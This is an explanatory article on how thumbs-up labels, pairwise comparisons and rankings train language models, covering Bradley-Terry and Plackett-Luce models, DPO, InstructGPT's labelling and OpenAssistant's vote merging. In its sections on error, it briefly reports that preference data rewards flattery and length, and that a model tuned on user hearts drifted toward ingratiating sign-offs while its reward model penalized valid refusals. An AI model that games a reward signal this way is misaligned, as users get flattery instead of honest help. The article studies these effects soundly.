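# Rankings and thumbs-up labels as human feedback for training language models

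## Thumbs, comparisons and rankings as training labels

In language model training, human feedback means people's judgements of the text a model produces. A developer collects people's judgements of the model's answers to various prompts, then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they approved. These people are called labellers, whether they are paid workers, volunteers or users of a chat product, and each stored judgement is a label. A label can be a single click on a thumbs-up button or a ranking of several answers from best to worst. The best-known procedure that uses such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which gained wide attention with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

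Feedback labels usually come after two other stages of training. A language model first learns to continue text from an enormous body of writing, and at that stage it makes a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the untuned model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Developers next train the model on sample conversations, which teach it the question-and-answer format. Training on the labels then shapes qualities such as tone, clarity and length.

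### Why developers ask people

Training needs some measure of success. Where a computer can check an answer, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests, developers can use that check. No such check exists for the quality of a poem, which Lambert illustrated by asking two commercial models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers on human feedback and found two broad motives for collecting it. Some researchers wanted to steer models towards socially desirable text, such as less toxic text. Others wanted more capable models and often had no clear metric to optimise.

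Developers also commission people to write good answers for the model to imitate. But this is slow, and Lambert argues that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) likewise observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The argument is most convincing for poems, summaries and everyday advice. It is weaker when the labeller cannot tell whether an answer is right, as with a long proof or a specialised medical question, because judging the answer may take nearly as much skill as writing it.

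### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a user asks, "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" and a model produces four answers. The table shows what one labeller might record about them.

| Answer | Text | Binary label | Rating (1 to 7) | Place in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Six minutes in boiling water, then into cold water so that it stops cooking." | good | 7 | 1 |
| B | "Six minutes." | good | 5 | 2 |
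| C | "It depends on the egg. Try a few times and see." | bad | 3 | 3 |
| D | "Twelve minutes." (This gives a hard yolk.) | bad | 1 | 4 |

A binary label marks a single answer as good or bad. Binary labels separate A and B from C and D, but they do not show that A is better than B. Labels from users who click thumbs up or thumbs down in a product are usually called thumbs feedback, and these users have normally seen only one of the four answers.

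A comparison is a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The chosen answer can still be unhelpful, and Lambert stresses that it need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. Kirk and colleagues found that most comparison tasks gave labellers no way to reject both answers, which they note may be a particular problem when judging harm.

A ranking orders three or more answers. Ranking four answers implies the result of all six possible comparisons between them, but it does not show which answers are acceptable. A rating scores one answer on a scale such as 1 to 7. If the labeller uses the scale consistently, ratings show both the order of the answers and how good each one is. Two answers tie if they receive equal ratings or if the labeller explicitly judges them equally good.

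Developers can convert some of these labels into others. They can turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one. The pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-generated ratings, come from this method. Developers can also turn ratings into binary labels by picking a cut-off, but they can't recover ratings from comparisons alone.

Many labelling projects ask how strongly labellers prefer one answer to another, then discard some of that detail before training. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for ties, and the researchers reduced each rating to a win or a loss. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar loss of detail at Meta, where labellers for Llama 3 graded the chosen answer as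 significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. The developers then merged the top two grades and discarded every comparison with a lower one. In the paper's experiments, preference models trained on finer grades were more accurate than those trained only on wins and losses. Including a certain proportion of ties in the training data also improved accuracy.

Researchers use "binary feedback" for two things. Liu and colleagues mean a choice between two answers, as does the title of *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026). Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, mean a reaction to one answer, such as a thumbs up or a heart emoji. Both kinds of data are stored as zeros and ones, so a 1 can mean either that the first answer beat the second or that somebody approved of a single answer. A paper that reports gains from "binary feedback" may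 be about either kind, and results for one do not carry over to the other.

### From comparisons to scores

Labellers can judge only a small fraction of what a model writes during training. In standard RLHF, developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the labellers. They usually take a language model and add a small output layer that gives an answer a single numerical score, given its prompt. They then fit the scores to the labellers' choices.

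The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Say the reward model gives the fuller egg answer, A, a score of 2.0 and the terse one, B, a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives A an 82 percent chance of winning. Equal scores would give 50 percent, and a difference of 3 would give 95 percent.

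Training works backwards from the choices to the scores. For each comparison the developer computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the verdict:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.20 and training pushes the two scores further apart. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.70 and training pushes the scores towards each other, with a stronger push than in the first case. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best predict the labellers' choices.

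The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a language model that drifts too far can get high scores for poor answers.

The formula simplifies preferences by giving each answer one score, so it cannot represent a group of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also reduces helpfulness, tone, length and taste to that single number. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which is a claim about its practical results rather than about how people form preferences.

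Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced to train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method works out each answer's score s from the language model's own probabilities, and its loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad s = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

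where p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer after the prompt, p_old is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β controls how closely the model must stay to that copy. This is the reward model's loss again, except that an answer's score is now β times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become.

### The missing zero point

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons can't determine the overall level of the scores. If the four egg answers have scores of 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 and −2.5, subtracting 10 from each changes none of the differences and therefore none of the predicted choices. A developer could not learn from any number of comparisons among these answers whether all four are excellent or all four are useless.

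Rafailov and colleagues state this in general form. Two reward functions r and r′ are equivalent if

$$r(x, y) - r'(x, y) = f(x)$$

for some function f that depends on the prompt alone. Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences, and they also lead to the same best language model under the penalised training described above. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons alone give no warrant for reading a score of 2.0 on the egg question as better than a score of 1.0 on a question about tax.

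DPO depends on this freedom. Rafailov and colleagues write the reward in terms of the language model's probabilities, which introduces a term that requires far too much computation to calculate. The term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's.

Developers who need a zero point choose one by convention. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes shifting all scores so that answers written by the labellers averaged 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the average score of the model's answers to a prompt from each answer's score, which makes reinforcement learning more stable. Neither adjustment adds information about whether an answer is good enough.

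A binary label does carry that information, because it refers to a threshold. Suppose a model uses σ(r) as the chance that a labeller will mark an answer good, which is roughly how training on binary labels works. Answer B's score of 0.5 then gives it a 62 percent chance of approval. Subtracting 10 from the score lowers that chance to less than one in ten thousand. Even a few labels would contradict one of these predictions.

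Each labeller sets their own threshold, however. A strict labeller may reject "Six minutes." for leaving out the cold water, while a lenient one accepts it, and both would still prefer A to B. These differences in strictness affect binary labels and ratings, but cancel out in comparisons. Labels from product data can be even harder to interpret. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users of the company's chatbot gave to its messages. Only about 0.1 percent of messages received a heart, and the researchers labelled all the others 0. A 0 could mean that the user disliked the answer, but far more often it must have meant that the user did not bother to react.

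### Random and systematic error

Labels of every type contain mistakes, and their effect depends heavily on whether they point in the same direction. Random errors come from slips, haste and near-arbitrary choices between similar answers. Suppose labellers comparing A with B press the wrong button one time in five. The share of verdicts for A drops from 82 to 69 percent, and the reward model fits a score difference of 0.8 instead of 1.5. The signal is weaker, but A stays ahead, and more labels make its lead more certain. Using several labellers per item also helps. If three labellers are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 90 percent of the time.

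Liu and colleagues build their method on this kind of averaging. They treat each labeller as a random draw from the population and assume that the verdicts are correct on average. They illustrate the idea with Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

Systematic error breaks that assumption. If most labellers favour longer answers, or answers that agree with what the user already believes, the average verdict is wrong and extra labels only make the reward model more confident in it. Lambert lists length, formatting, flattery and undue weight on an answer's opening words among the known biases of preference data. The agreement rate, which is how often two labellers give the same verdict on the same item, does not reveal such biases, because two people with the same bias will agree. Not all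 disagreement is error, either. Some of the 18 percent who prefer the terse egg answer may like terse answers, and the Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish their taste from a labelling mistake.

Han and colleagues found systematic error in the heart reactions. Users seldom reward a refusal, even a proper one, so the reward model sometimes penalized valid refusals. Filtering the data with a safety classifier helped only marginally, and the team relied instead on a separate reward model for safety. They then trained language models with different weights on the heart score. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight received 28 percent more hearts than the baseline but did worse on the researchers' own measures of helpfulness and safety. Too much of this training produced models that ended messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model predicted heart reactions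 well, but this did not prevent these problems, because the reactions themselves were biased. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions.

### Practice in 2026

Comparisons are the usual training format. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert says that "almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings", with ratings kept as a supplement. (Lambert uses "ranking" for any relative judgement, including a choice between two answers.) Thumbs are common in deployed products, where a user sees one answer and has little patience for a second. The textbook's 29 November 2026 edition mentions methods that train directly on such single-answer labels, such as KTO, but says that researchers have explored them in less detail.

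The larger change is that AI models now label many of the comparisons. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods now consist of AI-generated comparisons, and Lambert advises newcomers to begin with AI feedback. The leading companies still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage, and as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Outsiders therefore know little about the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models.

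Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels "low-noise and high-bias". An AI judge's labels are more consistent, but they repeat the same errors throughout the data, such as favoring long answers and the judge's own writing. The rule is a practitioner's summary, not a measurement, and "low-bias" is only relative, since Lambert lists human biases elsewhere in the book.

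## How InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers

OpenAI made the InstructGPT models by training GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, to follow users' instructions. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at a time, and the developers split each ranking into comparisons of two answers to train a reward model. Labellers later preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time. That result can't show how much the rankings contributed, because OpenAI also trained the models on answers that labellers wrote.

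### The labellers and their screen

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a labelling company. It tested candidates on flagging sensitive text, ranking several answers to a prompt and writing replies to delicate requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives rough cut-offs of 75 percent agreement with the researchers on flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. OpenAI therefore chose labellers partly because they agreed with its researchers, who acknowledge that the models reflect their own preferences as well as the labellers'. Of the 19 labellers who answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American.

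The labeller first rated the overall quality of each answer by itself, from 1 to 7, and marked yes-or-no flags, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. The labeller then saw all the answers together and ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. It trained the reward model only on the rankings and used the ratings and flags to help evaluate its models.

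The reward model's training set covered 33,207 prompts. OpenAI customers submitted 26,584 of these, and labellers wrote the rest. Ranking four answers for every prompt would have yielded about 199,000 comparisons, and ranking nine would have yielded about 1.2 million. The actual number was between these figures before the developers dropped ties from the training data.

Pairs of labellers from the training team agreed 72.6 percent of the time, where coin tosses would give 50 percent. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, so the screening probably does not explain the level of agreement. If every comparison had a right answer and labellers erred independently, each would have to be right about 84 percent of the time to produce 73 percent agreement. But some of the disagreement must come from differences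 in taste.

Most comparisons came from a single labeller, because a second opinion cost too much. No majority vote could therefore correct one person's mistake before it entered the training data. To check whether the reward model had merely learned the habits of particular people, the developers divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The model predicted the choices of the unfamiliar group with 69.6 percent accuracy, against 72.4 percent for the labellers it had learned from. It predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

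### Where the relative judgements came from

OpenAI favoured relative judgements before it worked on chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between two video clips, each lasting one to two seconds. Contractors could pick a clip, call the two equal or decline to compare them, and each comparison took three to five seconds on average. With about an hour of this feedback, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a scoring rule.

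The researchers chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested how each kind of label affects training, replacing the person with a program that knew each clip's true score. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in size. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The program never made a mistake, so this experiment could not test the claim about human consistency. That claim rests on the researchers' experience with their own tasks.

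For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers chose the best of four answers. On some tasks, the researchers agreed with each other only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues went back to pairs and collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained their labellers closely and monitored them throughout. The labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73 percent). InstructGPT's agreement rate is therefore about the same as that of OpenAI's own researchers on a narrower task.

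InstructGPT kept the reward model of the summary project but replaced pairs with rankings, and the stated reason was speed. Labellers spend much of their time reading. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) had already asked them for up to three comparisons among three summaries of the same passage, so that they didn't have to reread the passage for each pair, even though this would make the comparisons more closely correlated.

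### Counting pairs and bits

A ranking of K answers without ties orders every pair, which gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. Binary labels give fewer, because they order each good answer above each bad one but don't order the answers within each group. If a labeller marks g of the K answers good, the labels order g(K − g) pairs. In the egg example, two of the six pairs stay unordered, A against B and C against D. Binary labels order the most pairs when the answers are split evenly between good and bad, and none when the labeller marks every answer good.

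Four answers can be ranked in 24 different orders but labelled good or bad in only 16 different ways. The base-2 logarithm of each number gives the capacity of that kind of feedback in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

| Answers | Pairs settled by a ranking | Most pairs settled by binary labels | Bits in a ranking | Bits in binary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
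| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 6.9 | 5 |
| 9 | 36 | 20 | 18.5 | 9 |

For two or three answers, the binary labels can hold more information than the ranking, because they can distinguish a pair of good answers from a pair of bad ones and a ranking can't. For four answers, the ranking can hold slightly more information than the labels, and for nine it can hold about twice as much.

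These figures are upper limits. Four binary labels convey 4 bits only if good and bad marks are equally common. If a labeller approves of nine answers in ten, they convey about 1.9 bits. A ranking conveys less if its order is easy to guess, for instance because one answer comes from a much weaker model. Mistakes reduce both figures. A labeller who is right 84 percent of the time conveys only about a third of a bit per comparison about which answer is really better.

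The two totals also measure different kinds of information. A ranking of nine answers distinguishes close answers far better than thumbs-up labels do, which helps a reward model learn what makes one answer slightly better than another. But the ranking's 18.5 bits don't show whether even the best answer is good, whereas a single thumbs-up on that answer would. InstructGPT's labellers recorded this separately, through the ratings and flags.

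### Training on the pairs of one ranking

To train on a ranking, OpenAI took the reward model's loss for a single comparison and averaged it over all pairs from the same prompt:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$$

If the reward model gives the four egg answers scores of 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 and −2.5, and the labeller ranks them A, B, C, D, the average loss is 0.12. If the labeller swaps the middle two, the average rises to 0.37, and about three quarters of it comes from B and C, the only pair the reward model gets wrong. Dividing the loss by the number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight. Otherwise, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

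The developers first tried a simpler method, shuffling the comparisons from all the rankings into one dataset and treating each as a separate example. After a single pass through the data, the reward model had overfitted, meaning that it had adapted to the particular training texts and did worse on new ones. This happened because answers were repeated. In a ranking of nine, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so after shuffling, the same answer could be used in eight separate updates of the model. The reward model also overfitted quickly whenever the developers went through the data more than once.

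OpenAI stopped the overfitting by processing all pairs from a prompt together, in one update. The model scored each answer once and used that score in every pair that included the answer. This also saved computation, because nine answers needed nine passes through the model instead of 36, one for each pair.

Comparisons from the same ranking are not independent, even when they are processed together. Six unrelated comparisons could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of these correspond to an order of four answers. If the labeller puts A above B and B above C, then A must be above C, so comparing A with C adds no information. A labeller who misreads one answer out of nine and puts it last instead of first gets eight comparisons wrong, and one who misunderstands the prompt may make all 36 unreliable. A million comparisons from 33,000 rankings are therefore much less informative than a million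 comparisons from separate prompts.

### The Plackett-Luce model

A developer can also avoid pairs altogether and work out the probability of the whole ranking. The usual formula for this is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two answers. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best answer from the full set, removes it, picks the best of those left, and continues until one remains. At each step, an answer's chance of being picked is proportional to e raised to its score. For answers numbered from best to worst,

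$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_{i+1}} + \dots + e^{r_K}}$$

Suppose the labeller ranks only A, B and C, with scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Raising e to these scores gives about 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 9.41. The chance that A comes first is 7.39/9.41, or 79 percent. The chance that B then beats C is 1.65/2.02, or 82 percent. The ranking A, B, C therefore has a probability of 0.79 × 0.82, or about 64 percent. The next most likely order is B, A, C at 17 percent, and the reverse order, C, B, A, has a probability of less than 1 percent. With two answers there is only one step, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model again.

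Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, argue that splitting a ranking into pairs is statistically inefficient because it ignores how the pairs depend on one another. In the example, if the three comparisons among A, B and C were independent, there would be a 6 percent chance of a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No ranking can contain a circle, so a method that treats the pairs as independent gives some probability to results that can't occur. The loss is small here, because multiplying the three pairwise probabilities also gives the order A, B, C a probability of about 64 percent.

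The Plackett-Luce model makes a strong assumption, called Luce's axiom, that the odds between two answers do not depend on which other answers are shown. This is doubtful when some answers are nearly the same. Suppose B beats A 18 percent of the time when a labeller sees only those two. Under the model, adding a near copy of A with the same score lowers B's chance of first place to 10 percent, although people who prefer B to A presumably prefer it to the copy too. Near copies are common because labelling projects often draw several answers from the same model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that the axiom fails for similar models in Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on the answers of competing chatbots.

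### Reading time and the middle ranks

Ranking answers together takes less reading than comparing them in pairs. To judge all pairs among nine answers on separate screens, a labeller would have to read the prompt 36 times and each answer eight times. A ranking needs one reading of the prompt and, at least in principle, one of each answer. The saving is large for book summaries, where the labeller has to read a long passage first. Half of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model were no longer than 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, so most of the saving there must have come from reading the answers fewer times.

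But nobody needs every pair, so it is fairer to compare the two methods for the same amount of reading. A labeller who reads 36 answers can either rank four sets of nine, which gives 144 comparisons on four prompts, or judge 18 separate pairs on 18 different prompts. Ranking gives far more comparisons but covers less of what users ask. It also takes effort beyond the reading, since the labeller has to keep nine texts in mind. InstructGPT's individual ratings probably made this easier by providing a rough order.

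The middle of a long ranking is also less reliable than the ends. If the quality of nine answers follows a bell curve, most are close to the average, and the gap between the best answer and the runner-up is on average about twice the gap between the fourth and the fifth. If scores have a standard deviation of 2, a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model would put the top two in the right order about 75 percent of the time, and the fourth and fifth about 63 percent of the time. InstructGPT's agreement rate is a single figure for all comparisons, so agreement in the middle could be much lower.

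Labellers who can't choose between two answers can mark them as tied. Dropping ties, as OpenAI did, keeps some near-arbitrary verdicts out of the training data, but it also discards the information that the two answers are about equally good. Christiano and colleagues had kept their ties and trained the reward model to give each option in a tied pair an even chance of being preferred.

### What training on whole rankings gains

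Researchers have since tried to train language models directly on rankings, without a reward model in between. They have mostly used rankings by AI because human rankings are expensive. In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues added new answers to an existing set of human comparisons and used a reward model to sort them, since they found sorting by hand too slow and expensive. Their method, presented in 2024, uses a loss of the Plackett-Luce form, which compares the best answer with the rest, then the next best with those that remain.

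They reported that longer rankings generally gave better results, but the gain depended heavily on which answers they added. When they extended each pair with an answer from ChatGPT, their method scored 68.0 on a separate reward model and DPO scored 64.1. When the extra answer came from Alpaca, a weaker model, DPO was slightly ahead, at 59.3 against 58.7. With the ChatGPT answers, a simpler method of training on good examples and picking the highest-scoring of several outputs reached 63.8, so much of the improvement must have come from better text to learn from rather than from the longer rankings.

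Tang and Feng (2025) ran a cleaner comparison in *Beyond Pairwise*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model ranked them. Tang and Feng then trained copies of the Llama model on different parts of the same rankings. They trained one copy with DPO on only the best and worst answers, and another with a version of DPO that used all seven comparisons that follow from knowing the top two. They trained others with the Plackett-Luce model, using either the winner alone or the top two places in order.

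Tang and Feng also tried a Mallows model, in which an order is less likely the further it is from one central order. For a pair of answers, it gives the better one a fixed chance of winning, however much better it is. The AI model GPT-4.1-mini judged the results on two standard tests. The figures are percentages of wins against a reference model's answers. The length-controlled column corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

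| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 1.5 |
| DPO, seven pairs | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 11.5 |
| Plackett-Luce, winner of five | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 3.5 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two of five | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 3.5 |
| Mallows, best against worst | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 1.5 |
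| Mallows, top two of five | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 3.5 |

Splitting the ranking into pairs was the worst option. It took more than seven times as long as ordinary DPO and produced a weaker model. This does not contradict OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT, because OpenAI split rankings to train a reward model and processed each prompt's pairs together.

Tang and Feng's table supports a narrower conclusion than the case for richer feedback they use it to make. With the Plackett-Luce model, using all five answers raised the plain win rate by about eight points, and knowing the runner-up added nothing more. The length-controlled rate barely moved, which suggests that much of the gain came from longer answers. With the Mallows model, the plain win rate rose by over eight points from pairs alone, and using the top two places added about four more. Changing the assumption about how people choose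 therefore helped more than adding ranks did. Unlike ordinary pairs, the pairs in this experiment were the best and worst of five answers, so a reward model, standing in for a person, had to evaluate all five.

The advantage also depends on the judge. When Tang and Feng repeated the Arena-Hard test with GPT-5-mini as the judge, DPO won 25.9 percent of the time and the Mallows model with the top two places won 25.8 percent. With Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, the Mallows model with the top two places still beat DPO under this judge, 51.0 percent to 49.4, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error.

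Longer rankings did not bring further gains. When Tang and Feng trained the Mallows model on the top two, three and four places out of five, its length-controlled win rate fell from 42.0 to 41.1 and then 39.9. They suggest that the lower places are harder to order and so add noise, or burden the people who do the ranking. The experiment can't confirm the burden because no people took part. The evidence for noise is also thin, since the Arena-Hard results hardly changed and were highest with three places.

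Haldar and colleagues instead weight the ranks by how far apart they are. When their method treats the top answer of five as the preferred one, the last answer counts four times as much as the second. They report that two versions of the method consistently beat both a Plackett-Luce form of DPO and Tang and Feng's Mallows model, on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A reward model again ranked the answers, and the researchers kept only rankings in which neighbouring answers had clearly different scores. This removes the close calls that a person faces in the middle of a set of nine.

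## How OpenAssistant merged volunteers' rankings

OpenAssistant was a 2023 project in which volunteers built an open dataset for training an alternative to ChatGPT. Several volunteers ranked each set of answers independently, whereas most InstructGPT comparisons came from a single labeller. The organisers combined these sometimes conflicting rankings into a consensus label, a single label based on several labellers' judgements. They used a version of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987.

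*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings, created by more than 13,500 volunteers. The messages form trees, in which a prompt can have several replies and each reply can lead to a different conversation. Volunteers completed 10,968 of the 66,497 trees, and most of the others never got beyond the first prompt. English and Spanish make up 71 percent of the messages, according to the counts on the dataset's Hugging Face page.

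Volunteers also wrote most of the answers, playing the assistant, so the rankings mostly compare texts written by people. InstructGPT's labellers ranked model outputs instead.

### Volunteers, points and moderators

The project's website split the work into small tasks, such as writing a prompt, answering one, labelling a message or ranking several answers. Under the settings the paper documents, three volunteers reviewed each reply. They said whether it was spam and could flag problems such as the wrong language, personal information or hate speech. They also rated messages on five-point scales for qualities such as humour and politeness. The website automatically removed messages that several people marked as spam, and moderators reviewed the other flags.

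Volunteers earned points and competed on leaderboards. An answer could earn more points later if other volunteers ranked it highly, or lose points if they marked it as spam. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which listed the volunteers whose messages had attracted the most negative labels, reports and down-votes. These checks applied mainly to messages. Careless ranking produced no message for others to flag, so the main protection against it was to collect several rankings of the same answers.

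Moderation took a lot of work. The project closed in October 2023, and according to Willison, in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, its founder said the organisers could not justify the overhead of running the infrastructure and moderation teams.

A small number of very active volunteers did a significant share of the work, and Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data probably over-represent these people's values and interests. Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89 percent were men, and the median age was 26. Other volunteer projects have also relied heavily on a few people. *Aya Dataset* (2024) describes a multilingual collection in which one person did all the work for Zulu and another did all of it for Sindhi.

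### Instructions for ranking

Volunteers dragged the answers into order from best to worst, and could also mark all of them as factually incorrect. The guidelines told them to put accuracy and helpfulness first, and to mark down answers that lacked necessary warnings, were hard to read or buried the information in needless detail. They were told not to rank by length or by their own beliefs. An answer that admitted ignorance belonged below a correct answer but above an incorrect one. *Ranking assistant replies*, a set of instructions from LAION, the nonprofit behind the project, also told volunteers to compare every reply, not just pick out the best and worst.

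The project collected three rankings of each set of replies. Their length depended on settings that changed over time. The documented settings allowed at most two replies to a message, so a ranking under them was a single comparison. The ranks in a copy of the data on Hugging Face run from 0 to 15, so some sets were much larger.

Training on the merged rankings had mixed results. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning did slightly better on a set of language tests than one trained only on sample conversations, but it did worse on HumanEval, a programming test, scoring 0.15 against 0.20. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that part of the problem was that the reward model was trained on human-written answers and then had to score text unlike them. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether merging the rankings helped.

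### What a second and third opinion add

How much extra labellers help depends on how accurate each one is, and a developer can estimate that from their agreement rate. Suppose each labeller picks the better of two answers with probability p, and labellers err independently. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

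With an agreement rate of 73 percent, as for InstructGPT, each labeller is right about 84 percent of the time. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.93$$

A majority of five would be right about 97 percent of the time.

The 93 percent is an average over two cases. Three such labellers all agree in about 60 percent of comparisons, and they are then right 99 percent of the time. In the other 40 percent they split two to one, and the majority is right only 84 percent of the time, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave the developer with a single labeller's opinion.

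This arithmetic assumes that one answer really is better. On matters of taste, a majority vote only shows which taste is more common.

It also assumes that labellers are right more often than wrong, which an agreement rate can't confirm. Labellers who are each right 16 percent of the time also agree 73 percent of the time. If a common misconception lowers each person's accuracy to 40 percent, adding votes makes the result worse, since a majority of three is right 35 percent of the time and a majority of five only 32 percent.

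The weakest assumption is probably that labellers make mistakes independently. Suppose one comparison in ten misleads every labeller, for example because a fluent answer contains an error that nobody checks. For the overall agreement rate to stay at 73 percent, each labeller must be right about 82 percent of the time on the remaining comparisons. A majority of three is then right in 82 percent of all comparisons instead of 93 percent, and adding more labellers cannot raise this above 90 percent.

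A very active volunteer has only one vote in three on any set, which limits that person's influence but does not remove it. If the other two labellers agree on 73 percent of comparisons, the active volunteer decides the 27 percent on which they disagree.

### Ranked pairs

With two answers, a majority vote is enough. For longer rankings, Kilcher and colleagues treat the labellers as voters and the answers as candidates in an election. The ranked-pairs method works as follows:

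1. For every pair of answers, count how many labellers put each one above the other.
2. Sort the winning majorities from largest to smallest.
3. Go down the list and fix the order of each pair, but skip any result that would form a circle with those already fixed.
4. Take the answer that no fixed result places below another and put it first. Remove it, and repeat with the rest.

In the paper's example, two labellers rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three put A and B above C, and two of the three put A above B. These results don't conflict, so the method keeps them all, and the merged order is A, B, C.

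The method matters more when the majorities contradict one another. Suppose nine labellers rank three answers. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B.

| Majority | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 7 to 2 | Fixed |
| A over B | 6 to 3 | Fixed |
| C over A | 5 to 4 | Skipped, because A is already above B and B above C |

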